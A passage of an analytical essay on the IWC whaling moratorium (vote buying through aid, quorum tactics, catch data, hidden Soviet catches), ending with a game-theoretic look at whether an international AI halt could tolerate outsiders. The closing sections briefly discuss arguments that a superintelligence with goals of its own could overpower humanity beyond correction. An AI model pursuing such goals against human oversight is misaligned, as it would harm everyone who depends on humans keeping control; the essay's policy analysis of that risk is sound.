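Japan's aid to a country rose only after that country had joined its side, as one would expect if Japan had promised a reward and then paid it. Long-standing friendship explains this timing less well, because a friendly country should already have been receiving the extra aid.

The opposing donors began cutting aid about three years before the countries changed sides, so most of the cuts cannot have been punishment for votes. Once Dippel accounted for this earlier decline, the apparent punishment disappeared in the full sample, but some of it remained in the comparison limited to IWC members. The figures suggest that countries losing Western aid were more likely to turn to Japan, but they cannot show whether Japan approached these countries or they approached Japan.

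The estimates depend heavily on a few Caribbean islands. Japan's aid clearly rose after each of the four countries with the most influence on the results (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, and St Kitts and Nevis) joined its side. Only Dominica had an obvious fall in aid from the opposing donors afterwards. An extra $18 per head would be about $1.3 million a year for an island of 70,000 people. The same amount per head would be implausibly large for a country the size of Cameroon, so the average is a poor guide to what Japan's larger allies received.

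Another possible explanation is that a new government wanted closer ties with Japan in general, and so both sought its aid and supported it on whaling. Dippel partly controls for this by including how often each recipient voted with each donor in the UN General Assembly. The study covers only official aid, so it is not evidence for or against the claims about hotel bills and travel.

Japan's exit from the IWC in 2019 does not show whether aid had bought its allies' votes. Japan is still a large aid donor and still wants support for whaling, so even bought allies would have a reason to keep supporting whaling. In 2024, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution to resume commercial whaling. Grettel Delgadillo of Humane Society International, quoted in Inquirer's *Peru keeps moratorium on commercial whaling*, took this as a sign of Japan's continuing influence, but Antigua and Barbuda may instead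 have believed in its own proposal.

### The majority of one in 2006

If Japan was buying votes, its reason for paying is not obvious, because its side never came near the majority needed to lift the ban. Dippel argues that American pressure over trade and fishing had made leaving the IWC costly, so Japan preferred to work from inside, where a simple majority was enough for many lesser decisions.

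Japan's side won its first important majority in June 2006, when the IWC met in St Kitts and Nevis and adopted the St Kitts and Nevis Declaration by 33 votes to 32. The declaration called the moratorium "no longer necessary" and proposed to "normalise" the IWC, which meant returning it to regulating whaling. *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaigners' statement on Scoop, called the result a historic change and noted that the pro-whaling side had not held a majority for a quarter of a century.

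The declaration was a resolution, so it had no legal effect on the moratorium. Lifting the ban would have required 49 of the same 65 votes, 16 more than Japan's side had. At the same meeting Japan failed to win approval for its coastal communities to take 150 minke whales a year and failed to abolish the Southern Ocean sanctuary.

Hoping to use the result to start wider reform, Japan invited every IWC member to a conference in Tokyo in February 2007. Only 35 countries came, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024). Attendees asked the IWC to allow secret ballots and coastal whaling, but it allowed neither. In 2007, members mostly stopped voting on disputed questions and tried to negotiate instead. By 2018, when the members adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, the majority had clearly reversed.

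### Who pays the dues, and who is in the room

A member that falls too far behind with its dues can lose its vote, so an outside supporter can gain influence cheaply by paying a poor country's dues. In July 2011, a year after the Sunday Times investigation, the IWC agreed that governments must pay by bank transfer from a government account. It had previously accepted payments such as cash and cheques, which made it easier to hide where the money came from. The new rule made direct payment by a third party harder, but a donor could still give money to a government that then paid its own dues.

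The 2011 meeting also ended in a dispute over attendance. Latin American governments wanted a vote on the South Atlantic sanctuary, and Japan and its allies left the room to deprive the meeting of a quorum, the minimum attendance needed for a decision. The members agreed to seek a consensus before the next meeting and, if they failed, to vote at the start of it. BBC's *Whaling* reported that they also had to spend the year deciding what a quorum meant. The commission voted on the sanctuary in 2012, and the proposal failed.

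The same tactic worked again in 2022. Simmonds, the director of science at the campaign group OceanCare, writes that the chairman had to announce that there was no quorum for the sanctuary proposal. Most of the missing delegates were later seen in the lobby of a nearby hotel, probably watching the meeting online. The remaining delegates argued over how to interpret the ambiguous rules, but the proposal never came to a vote. Because of hardship caused by the pandemic, some members at that meeting had been allowed to vote despite having paid no dues since 2020.

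Blocking a proposal by walking out usually takes more governments than voting it down. The IWC's quorum is a majority of its members, or 45 of 88. At the 2024 meeting, which 68 governments attended, 24 would have had to leave to break the quorum, but 14 votes were enough to defeat the sanctuary. The 2022 walkout therefore suggests either that attendance was low or that the sanctuary's opponents were unsure they had a quarter of the votes.

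In 2024 the members considered three ways to change the quorum rule but could not agree on any. The acting chairman, Nick Gales of Australia, ruled that, for that meeting, a quorum counted at the start of a session would last until the session ended, so delegates could no longer stop a vote by leaving halfway through. Gales also suspended the rules that restrict members with unpaid dues, following the practice of earlier meetings.

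Even so, only 57 governments had the right to vote by the day of the decisions. In a group of that size, 15 opponents can block a Schedule change, compared with 23 if all 88 members vote. Absences therefore make each remaining vote more valuable. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), Antigua and Barbuda argued that voting rights should not depend on dues, because the link kept developing countries out of decisions. Ending the link would also remove one reason for an outsider to pay a poor country's dues. Members agreed only to encourage payment and the use of payment plans.

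### What the three-quarters rule prevented

The three-quarters rule kept a brief majority from ending the moratorium. The two sides split 33 to 32 in 2006, so a handful of small states could have decided the matter under a simple majority. The vote might have split differently under that rule, since both sides would have had even more reason to recruit, but the ban would still have depended on which side brought more allies to each meeting.

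The rule also protected whaling interests. The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary won more than half the votes in 2018, 2024 and 2026 but failed each time. Aid could therefore help Japan hold a blocking minority and win one symbolic resolution, but it could not buy a return to commercial whaling under IWC rules.

Dippel concludes that small countries' willingness to sell their votes is a reason to reconsider giving every state an equal vote. International bodies might instead require a double majority of member states and the populations they represent, as the European Union does. This would make small islands' votes much less attractive to a buyer. The effect on whaling is hard to predict because the two most populous members disagreed. China voted with Japan on 93 percent of proposals in 2001, while India voted against Japan on nearly every proposal between 1991 and 2006.

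## Did the ban protect whales while three countries kept hunting?

The ban protected whales, though less than its strongest supporters claim. Catches of the largest species had collapsed before 1986, because whalers had killed so many and the IWC had tightened its rules. The moratorium's main direct effect was to reduce the hunting of minke whales. Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed about 43,000 whales since it began, but their yearly catch is around a tenth of what it was before the ban. The Soviet Union did far more damage before the moratorium, by secretly breaking the IWC's rules while it was a member.

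### Catches before and after the ban

Whalers killed about 243,000 whales worldwide in the ten years to 1983, according to the yearbook of the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, a Norwegian body that collected the industry's catch reports. Soviet whalers killed about 97,000 of them. The IWC's *Total Catches* covers the years from the start of the moratorium to 2022. Adding up the two sets of figures gives these totals for the three holdouts.

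| Period | Japan | Norway | Iceland | All three, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–83 | 76,800 | 18,800 | 5,700 | 10,100 |
| 1985/86–1989 | 6,363 | 798 | 362 | 1,500 |
| 1990s | 4,250 | 2,931 | 0 | 700 |
| 2000s | 8,140 | 5,665 | 458 | 1,400 |
| 2010s | 4,659 | 5,361 | 1,047 | 1,100 |
| 2020–22 | 880 | 1,661 | 149 | 900 |

The catch doubled between the 1990s and the 2000s, as Japan expanded its research whaling and Norway expanded its commercial hunt. The exemptions therefore allowed whaling to grow under the ban, although it stayed far below its earlier level.

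| Legal basis since the ban | Whales killed to 2022 | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 27,702 | Norway 16,127, Soviet Union 6,056, Japan 5,519 |
| Special permit | 18,557 | Japan 17,637, Iceland 562, Norway 289, South Korea 69 |
| Reservation | 1,454 | Iceland |
| Outside the IWC | 1,136 | Japan |

These add up to 48,849 whales, not counting those killed by indigenous subsistence hunters. About 87 percent of the whales the three holdouts killed were minkes, the only species Norway has taken. Japan has also killed sei and Bryde's whales, and Iceland killed 1,000 fin whales between 2006 and 2022. Nobody has reported killing a blue whale since the ban, though Iceland's fin whale catch included three hybrids of the two species.

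### Which whales recovered?

Industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, according to a study announced in *New paper on global whaling totals* (Clapham, 2014). As one species became scarce, whalers moved on to the next, so when the ban began some stocks were close to extinction while others were still plentiful.

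The humpback recovery is the best known. Some 50,000 humpbacks were on their yearly migration to Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). But the moratorium did not start this recovery. The IWC had already protected humpbacks in the 1960s, and whalers reported killing only 16 in 1973/74. The moratorium has stopped anyone from hunting humpbacks again now that they are numerous.

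Other humpback populations have recovered less well. Science reported an older estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 humpbacks around the South Pacific islands, only 20 to 25 percent of the original population. Soviet whalers had almost wiped out the right whales of the eastern North Pacific, whale biologist Phil Clapham recounted in the Vashon Beachcomber. A hunting ban helps such a small population only slowly, and it doesn't prevent deaths from other causes. North Atlantic right whales are still critically endangered decades after whalers stopped hunting them, because ships hit them and fishing gear entangles them.

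### Would whaling have shrunk anyway?

Most of the decline in whaling came before the moratorium. Catches of large whales, excluding minkes, fell 95 percent, from 31,905 in 1973/74 to 1,683 in 1982/83. The number of catcher boats fell from 166 to 23. South Africa stopped whaling after 1975 and Australia after 1978. The international association of whaling companies had disbanded in 1970.

Whale oil production fell by 95 percent over the same decade, but production of meat and blubber fell by only about two-thirds. By 1983 whalers depended mainly on selling meat, which had a market in only a few countries. The fall in oil production does not by itself prove that demand had disappeared, since catching fewer whales also reduces oil production.

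The IWC can take credit for some of this earlier decline. In 1979 it banned factory ships from hunting any whales except minkes, in an amendment reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission. The reported catch of sperm whales then fell from 8,655 to 2,211 in a single season. Such a sudden fall is more likely to have come from the new rule than from a drop in demand.

Minke whaling, which the 1979 rule allowed, was not shrinking. Whalers killed about 9,000 to 12,500 minkes each year from 1974 to 1983. Brazil, South Korea, Spain and Peru were still whaling in 1983, and none of them hunts whales commercially today. The moratorium therefore ended some hunting that showed no sign of ending on its own.

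Norway offers a rough test of what might have happened without a binding ban. Its objection left it free to hunt, yet its average annual catch fell from about 1,880 minke whales before the ban to about 510 from 1993 to 2022. Weak demand and high costs probably explain much of this fall. EIA describes Norway's whaling industry as "in crisis". The test is only rough because the ban still affected Norway indirectly, through foreign disapproval and the loss of export markets.

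Those markets closed because of a second treaty, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES). Its members banned commercial trade in great whale products in deference to the IWC, according to a joint statement by 32 campaign groups, published by OceanCare. Norway made a reservation to this ban too, and repeatedly tried to overturn it. The Animal Welfare Institute found that Norway exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products over 15 years. So the holdouts could still trade with one another, but they could not build a wider market. The campaign groups acknowledge that most whales killed today never enter international trade, though the ban may be one reason for that.

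How many whales the moratorium saved depends on what you assume would have happened without it. The campaign groups say it saved hundreds of thousands, and note that whalers killed about 38,000 a year in the decades before it. But by 1983 the commercial catch was only about 11,400. If it had stayed at that level until 2022, whalers would have killed about 370,000 more whales than they did. If it had fallen as steeply as Norway's, they would have killed about 65,000 more. Neither figure is a forecast, but the second shows how much the larger claims depend on assuming that demand would have stayed high.

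### The secret Soviet catch

The Soviet Union signed the whaling convention in 1946, but from 1948 its fleets ignored catch limits, hunted protected species and sent the IWC false figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. They killed 48,721 humpbacks in the Antarctic but reported 2,710, and they killed more than 3,300 southern right whales but reported four.

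Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the cheating mainly to Soviet economic planning. The state set production targets without regard to how many whales there were, and a senior officer on one factory ship gave the order to "leave a desert behind us". The state also added three large fleets and two medium-sized ones in the five years from 1959, when other countries were already running short of whales.

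Most of the Soviet fleet kept two sets of records, one for the IWC and an accurate one for internal use, according to KCAW's *The secret history of Soviet whaling* (2014). Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* reports that captains also disguised their ships. When foreign observers came aboard, some of the crew could distract them with a fake celebration and a bottle of vodka while others brought an illegal whale on deck.

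Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how Japanese observers helped hide illegal Soviet catches by agreeing to record three undersized whales as two larger, legal ones. Japan benefited from the catch because the Soviet Union was supplying it with whale meat at the time.

The truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told the American biologist Robert Brownell that the Soviet figures were false, according to NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency. Former Soviet whaling biologists had kept the real data, and Yablokov published the first account in 1994. Yulia Ivashchenko later found the true North Pacific figures in Russian archives.

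### Secret cheating compared with open refusal

The Soviet Union's unreported catch alone was more than four times what Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed since the moratorium began. The comparison is not quite fair, because the whole industry was much larger in the Soviet period and the legal catch limits were too high. But the Soviet fleets also killed the whales that could least withstand hunting, while the three later holdouts have mostly hunted minkes.

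Secrecy also caused harm because the IWC based its decisions on false data. Soviet whalers in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to catch more females, which were by then the more depleted sex. When a government openly reports its catch, scientists can at least take it into account.

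The cheating also harmed members that obeyed the rules, though they did not know it was the cause. Soviet fleets killed more than 25,000 humpbacks south of New Zealand between 1959 and 1961, and the population crashed. The shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand, which depended on those humpbacks, had to close.

Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the IWC knew the Soviet Union was breaking the rules, but probably not by how much. For years the Soviet government opposed putting international observers on whaling ships. The large-scale cheating stopped when the observer scheme began in 1972, although some fleets falsified data for a few more years. Better inspection did more to stop the cheating than the Soviet Union's membership had done in the previous 24 years.

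After the 1982 vote, the Soviet Union was briefly an open holdout. It reported killing 3,028 minkes under its objection in each of the ban's first two seasons, then ended the hunt in 1987. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the halt to the moratorium and the high cost of running the last fleet.

A country that holds out openly can still become harder to check. In 2023, Norway stopped requiring the electronic "blue boxes" that monitored its whaling boats, and EIA says that no monitoring has replaced them. Other governments can also get used to an open exemption. The Animal Welfare Institute complained that the IWC had been almost silent about Norway since 2001 while continuing to pass resolutions against Japan's research whaling.

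### The Hobart meeting and Iceland's bill

The moratorium survived its latest challenge at the IWC's Hobart meeting, which ended on 2 October 2026. Mongabay reported that Grenada, which was not a co-sponsor, withdrew Antigua and Barbuda's pro-whaling resolution on the last day. OceanCare's *IWC70* attributes the withdrawal to strong opposition from many other members, and says that Antigua and Barbuda then tried and failed to block an increase in the commission's budget.

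Antigua and Barbuda had proposed similar resolutions in 2022 and 2024. *Whose Whales?* (Gilkes, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about two-thirds of the country's people opposed commercial whaling. Eleven local environmental groups asked the prime minister to withdraw the resolution. Gilkes is a conservationist who opposes the government's policy, but the survey at least suggests the policy does not reflect strong public demand for whaling.

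The larger change may come in Iceland, where the government plans to submit a whaling bill to parliament in February 2027. News reports differ on whether the bill will ban whaling. *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle on 12 September 2026, says the bill would include "a permanent ban on whaling". A later version carried by AsiaOne, *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), says only that the bill could ban whaling, and that the government's website described several options under consideration, with particular attention to a permanent ban.

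The later version is safer to rely on because it corrects the stronger claim and reports the government's statement more fully. A ban is therefore likely to be one of the options but is not yet certain. The government's majority in parliament would help it pass one. Iceland's only remaining whaling company has a five-year licence issued in 2024. By 9 September 2026 it had killed 80 fin whales out of a season quota of 150. The International Union for Conservation of Nature classifies fin whales as vulnerable.

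If Iceland bans whaling, it will do so through its own politics, 20 years after it resumed the commercial hunt. The IWC has no power to make it stop. Protests, animal-welfare concerns and the fact that only one company makes up the industry have made a ban easier to pass, and foreign governments' disapproval of whaling has probably helped.

### Has the commission outlived its use?

In August 2024, Peter Bridgewater, a former chairman of the IWC, and three co-authors argued in the journal Nature that governments should close the commission. They called the moratorium a "huge achievement", but said the IWC had "so little to show" for the four decades since. They wanted national governments to manage whaling, and worrying trends in whale numbers to be monitored under another treaty, the Convention on the Conservation of Migratory Species of Wild Animals (CMS). In their view, the main threats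 to whales are now ship strikes, pollution and climate change.

In *Is the International Whaling Commission a ‘zombie’ organisation that should be disbanded?*, Perry replied for EIA that the IWC already works on those threats and on accidental capture in fishing gear, which Perry considers the most serious threat. The IWC's network has trained more than 1,850 people in 42 countries to free entangled whales. Perry also argued that the IWC provides some oversight of the countries still whaling and that the moratorium prevents others from starting.

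The two sides also disagreed about Australia's 2014 court victory over Japan. Bridgewater and his co-authors wrote that it had "no discernible impact on whale conservation". Perry replied that it had forced Japan to stop whaling in the Antarctic. The catch figures mostly support Bridgewater. Japan killed about 200 whales a year there in the last four seasons before the judgment took effect, and about 334 a year after it resumed the hunt in 2015. The ruling may still have contributed to Japan's final departure from the Antarctic in 2019, as the campaign groups claim. Perry adds that it helped persuade Rakuten, a large online retailer, to stop selling whale products.

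The case against closing the IWC is stronger on what would replace it. Iceland, Japan, Russia and the United States are not parties to the CMS, so its rules would not bind them. Norway is a party but has reservations covering several whale species. The campaign groups also warn that CITES could allow international trade in whale products again if the IWC and its moratorium ended.

Bridgewater's proposal would make little immediate difference to the number of whales that Norway, Iceland and Japan kill, since all three already set their own limits. The greater risk would come from countries that do not hunt now, because the rule against starting would no longer apply to them. Some whale stocks are becoming large enough to hunt again, although weak demand for the meat might still discourage these countries.

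## When can an agreement tolerate outsiders, and is AI such a case?

An agreement can tolerate outsiders if the harm they do is small compared with the harm its members prevent, but not for long if a single outsider can undo everyone else's restraint. Whaling meets the first condition. AI may not, because many supporters of an AI agreement fear that one superintelligence anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If they are right, members could tolerate an outsider only while it lacked the means to build one. By two published estimates of AI progress, an outsider with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would catch up in about three to four years.

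### Total effort and the weakest participant

The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts international goals by how countries' efforts combine. Some goals, such as limiting climate change, depend on total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so other countries can make up for one that does nothing, and partial success is still worth having.

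Other goals depend on the weakest participant. Smallpox remained a threat to every country as long as it was spreading in any of them. The rest of the world could safely stop vaccinating only after the last natural infection, which occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Countries also stay out for different reasons. When a goal depends on total effort, each country is tempted to free-ride on the others' restraint. Free riding was less of a problem with smallpox, because a country that failed to stop the disease suffered from it too. The countries that delayed eradication mostly lacked the means to do their part.

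### Why self-enforcing agreements tend to stay small

No world government can make a state join a treaty or keep to it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member is better off staying than leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined such treaties with two mathematical models. In both, agreements could do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation when many countries shared the resource. The best-known result is that a self-enforcing agreement attracts many members only when cooperation brings little benefit.

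A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Each country that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.6. If all 100 restrained themselves, each would lose 10 and gain 60.

The agreement will nevertheless stop at 17 members. With 17, each member receives 10.2, just more than its cost of 10. If one left, the remaining 16 would receive only 9.6 each and would give up, so no member can leave without ending the agreement. An eighteenth member would gain by leaving, because the other 17 would carry on and it would save 10 while losing only 0.6.

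| Benefit to every country when one restrains itself | Net gain per country if all 100 do | Members of a self-enforcing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 290 | 4 |

When the benefit is large, a few countries gain enough from one another's restraint to go ahead without the rest. The others know this and stay out. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation varies with the problem, from fewer than three to at least 200.

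The model assumes that restraint is equally burdensome for every country, so it does not apply well to the NPT's full membership of 191 parties. Most of them had no weapons programme to give up, just as most members of the IWC had no whaling fleet. An AI agreement would probably attract many members for the same reason, since few countries have companies that build frontier AI. The model is a better guide to how those few would behave.

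### How trade limits can enlarge an agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the standard example of a treaty that overcame free riding. It bans parties from trading those chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-parties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to make countries join. The threat was credible because the ban would also have served the members' interests. Without it, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

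Extending the earlier example shows how such a ban works. Suppose each country's restraint is again worth 0.6 to every country, losing trade with any one country costs 0.2, and members may not trade with outsiders. If there are only 20 members, a country that joins gains access to 20 markets and loses 79, so it stays out. If there are 74 members, it gains 74 markets and loses 25. The net gain of 49 markets is worth 9.8, more than the 9.4 that restraint costs it after counting its own benefit, so it joins. Every remaining country then has an even stronger reason to join.

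A trade ban can therefore discourage countries from joining a small agreement and encourage them to join a large one. In practice, the members' share of the trade matters more than their number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, points out that the supply of advanced AI chips is extremely concentrated. American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. According to MIRI, no outsider could realistically produce state-of-the-art chips if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. A few governments could thus give other countries a strong reason to join from the start.

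The Montreal Protocol also rewarded countries for joining. Rich members had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 to cover poorer members' costs, and developing countries had looser limits at first. The problem was unusually easy to solve because ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made ozone-depleting chemicals were the best placed to sell the substitutes. An AI company that stopped building stronger models would have no such substitute to sell.

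Trade penalties have limits even where the incentives are right. Barrett warns that more severe punishments are usually less credible, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Governments that expect penalties may also insist on weaker rules to avoid them. Negotiators planned to extend the Montreal ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but dropped the idea as impractical. A ban on goods and services made with forbidden AI would be at least as hard to enforce, since a customs officer cannot see which model wrote a program.

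The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had no comparable penalty for staying out, and the United States never ratified it. Its members agreed that a country that missed its target would have to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But a country could reject that later target or ignore it too, so the penalty in effect depended on the offender's willingness to accept it. In 2005, Canada's emissions were 30 percent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it.

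### Three invented examples

How much an outsider matters depends on how the harm adds up. The numbers in these three examples are invented.

A population of 100,000 whales grows by 3 percent a year, or 3,000 whales in the first year. If outsiders kill 1,000 a year, the stock still grows to about 123,000 after ten years, compared with 134,000 without hunting. Members lose something by tolerating the hunt, but the agreement succeeds, much as the real moratorium did while three countries kept whaling. But if outsiders killed 4,000 a year, more than the stock adds, it would shrink slowly at first and disappear in about 47 years.

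**Independent risks.** Each of *n* outsiders has a chance *p* of causing a disaster. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If five outsiders each independently have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. Persuading one of them to join reduces that to 7.8 percent, and each additional member lowers it by nearly the same amount. The spread of nuclear weapons resembles this case, because each new arsenal adds some danger of accident or war.

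Time matters as much as the number of outsiders. If each outsider has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, five outsiders have a 64 percent chance of causing at least one in ten years. The formula also assumes that outsiders do not affect one another. If they all copied the same faulty design, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster would be lower. If they raced one another and took fewer precautions, *p* would rise.

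Suppose instead that one success anywhere destroys everyone, and that each outsider independently has a 50 percent chance of succeeding before anyone finds a way to make the technology safe. With five outsiders, the chance of catastrophe is 97 percent. Persuading one to join reduces it only to 94 percent, and persuading four still leaves it at 50 percent. It falls to zero only if all five join. When each outsider is likely to succeed, an agreement provides little protection until everyone has joined.

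### Which example does AI resemble?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt to prevent superintelligence must extend to all countries. They accept that humanity could probably survive many harms from AI, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks and state surveillance, but they think it might not survive a superintelligence with goals of its own. They also think that no current training method reliably gives an AI the goals its developers intend, and that people could not undo the mistake of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

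Their argument also depends on how fast AI could improve. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help build a better one, and Scher and colleagues think this might produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Other governments would then have little time to notice an outsider's project and respond.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take the opposite view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform society. A new AI capability has no effect until people build products around it and organisations learn to use them, and safety rules slow adoption further in settings where mistakes are dangerous, such as hospitals. They expect accidents and misuse, but think societies can manage these with regulation, better defences and limits on what AI systems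 may do without human approval. They regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as a much more speculative risk.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an outsider's AI is more like whaling or the independent risks. It would add to the total harm, but other countries could defend themselves, and each additional member would make the world somewhat safer. A strict agreement would also be less needed. They oppose controls meant to stop AI from spreading, partly because these are hard to enforce and concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have the technology.

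The feedback that Scher and colleagues describe became more plausible in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that research at the AI company Anthropic had sped up over the past year and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase. Tadepalli (2026) recounts this estimate in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, but puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought to make use of its faster researchers. Even the lower figure would mean that AI is already helping to improve AI.

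That doesn't settle the dispute, because progress can speed up in a laboratory and still have slow effects outside it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a much more intelligent system could overpower everyone else before they could stop it. No one can test this safely, and experience with weaker systems is only indirect evidence.

Outsiders would be a problem for a restraint agreement even on the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders having good AI. If members stopped improving their AI, an outsider that continued would eventually overtake them and gain a military and commercial advantage. Members would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement, whether or not superintelligence could destroy anyone.

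An outsider's motives would also differ from those of a typical free rider. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own people has no reason to build it, whatever other countries do. The most likely holdout is therefore a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or that it can control superintelligence. Better evidence of the danger might persuade such a government to join, whereas a free rider would stay out despite already believing the evidence.

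Governments that adopt a strict halt will probably do so because they fear the fatal case. They could tolerate an outsider only while it remained unable to build a dangerous system, so they would need to know how long that would last.

### How long could members tolerate an outsider?

An outsider with few chips can still make progress, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Suppose a dangerous system needs *G* times the training compute that an outsider has, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years it has fallen by a^t, and the outsider catches up when a^t equals *G*. The time is therefore

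t = ln G / ln a

If the outsider has a hundredth of the necessary compute, *G* is 100. The outsider catches up in 4.2 years if *a* is 3, and in 2.6 years if *a* is 6.

The lower rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold improvement each year. Its range of 5 to 14 months would put the catch-up time for *G* = 100 between 2.8 and 7.8 years. The paper covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later training that has produced many recent gains.

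The higher rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. The paper used three families of Meta models to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate was a sixfold gain each year, with a range of 1 (no improvement) to 50. The outsider would catch up in 1.2 years at the top of that range but never at the bottom.

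Other estimates are higher still. The research group Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 that includes later training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the compute needed to match an existing capability, a measure closer to an outsider's situation, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on the method. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

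| Yearly gain (*a*) | Source of the rate | Years if *G* = 10 | Years if *G* = 100 | Years if *G* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | MIRI | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The table shows that chip controls alone delay an outsider for only a limited time. Making the outsider's chip shortage ten times worse adds only 2.1 years at the lowest of these rates and less than one year at the highest. Nuclear controls do not lose their value this way, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall several-fold every year.

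The outsider's own supply of chips may change too. If its compute grew by a factor of *h* each year, the wait would be ln G / (ln a + ln h) years. With *a* at 3, doubling its compute every year would shorten the wait from 4.2 years to 2.6. If its chips wore out and it lost a fifth of its compute each year, the wait would lengthen to 5.3 years.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and recent disclosures suggest that it may be less than many people assumed. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on how to set limits for AI developers. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better methods had become the main source of growth in capability. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude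 models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10^26 operations. The main Californian and New York laws use that threshold to define frontier AI.

Kaplan gave no yearly rate for the formula, but the disclosure affects *G*. An outsider able to perform 10^24 operations would need 100 times as much compute to build a system that takes 10^26, but only 10 times as much for one that takes 10^25. On a forum the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news very bad for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more.

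### Why the rate could be faster or slower

Progress may have accelerated since these estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict a fixed set of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the models' errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The same measure can't simply replace *a*, because improvement on broader tests of capability has not sped up as much, according to 机器之心.

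An outsider with little compute might also progress more slowly than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with and without important innovations. They could explain less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had attributed to better methods between 2012 and 2023. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They conclude that better methods have helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. But their experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI notes that they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

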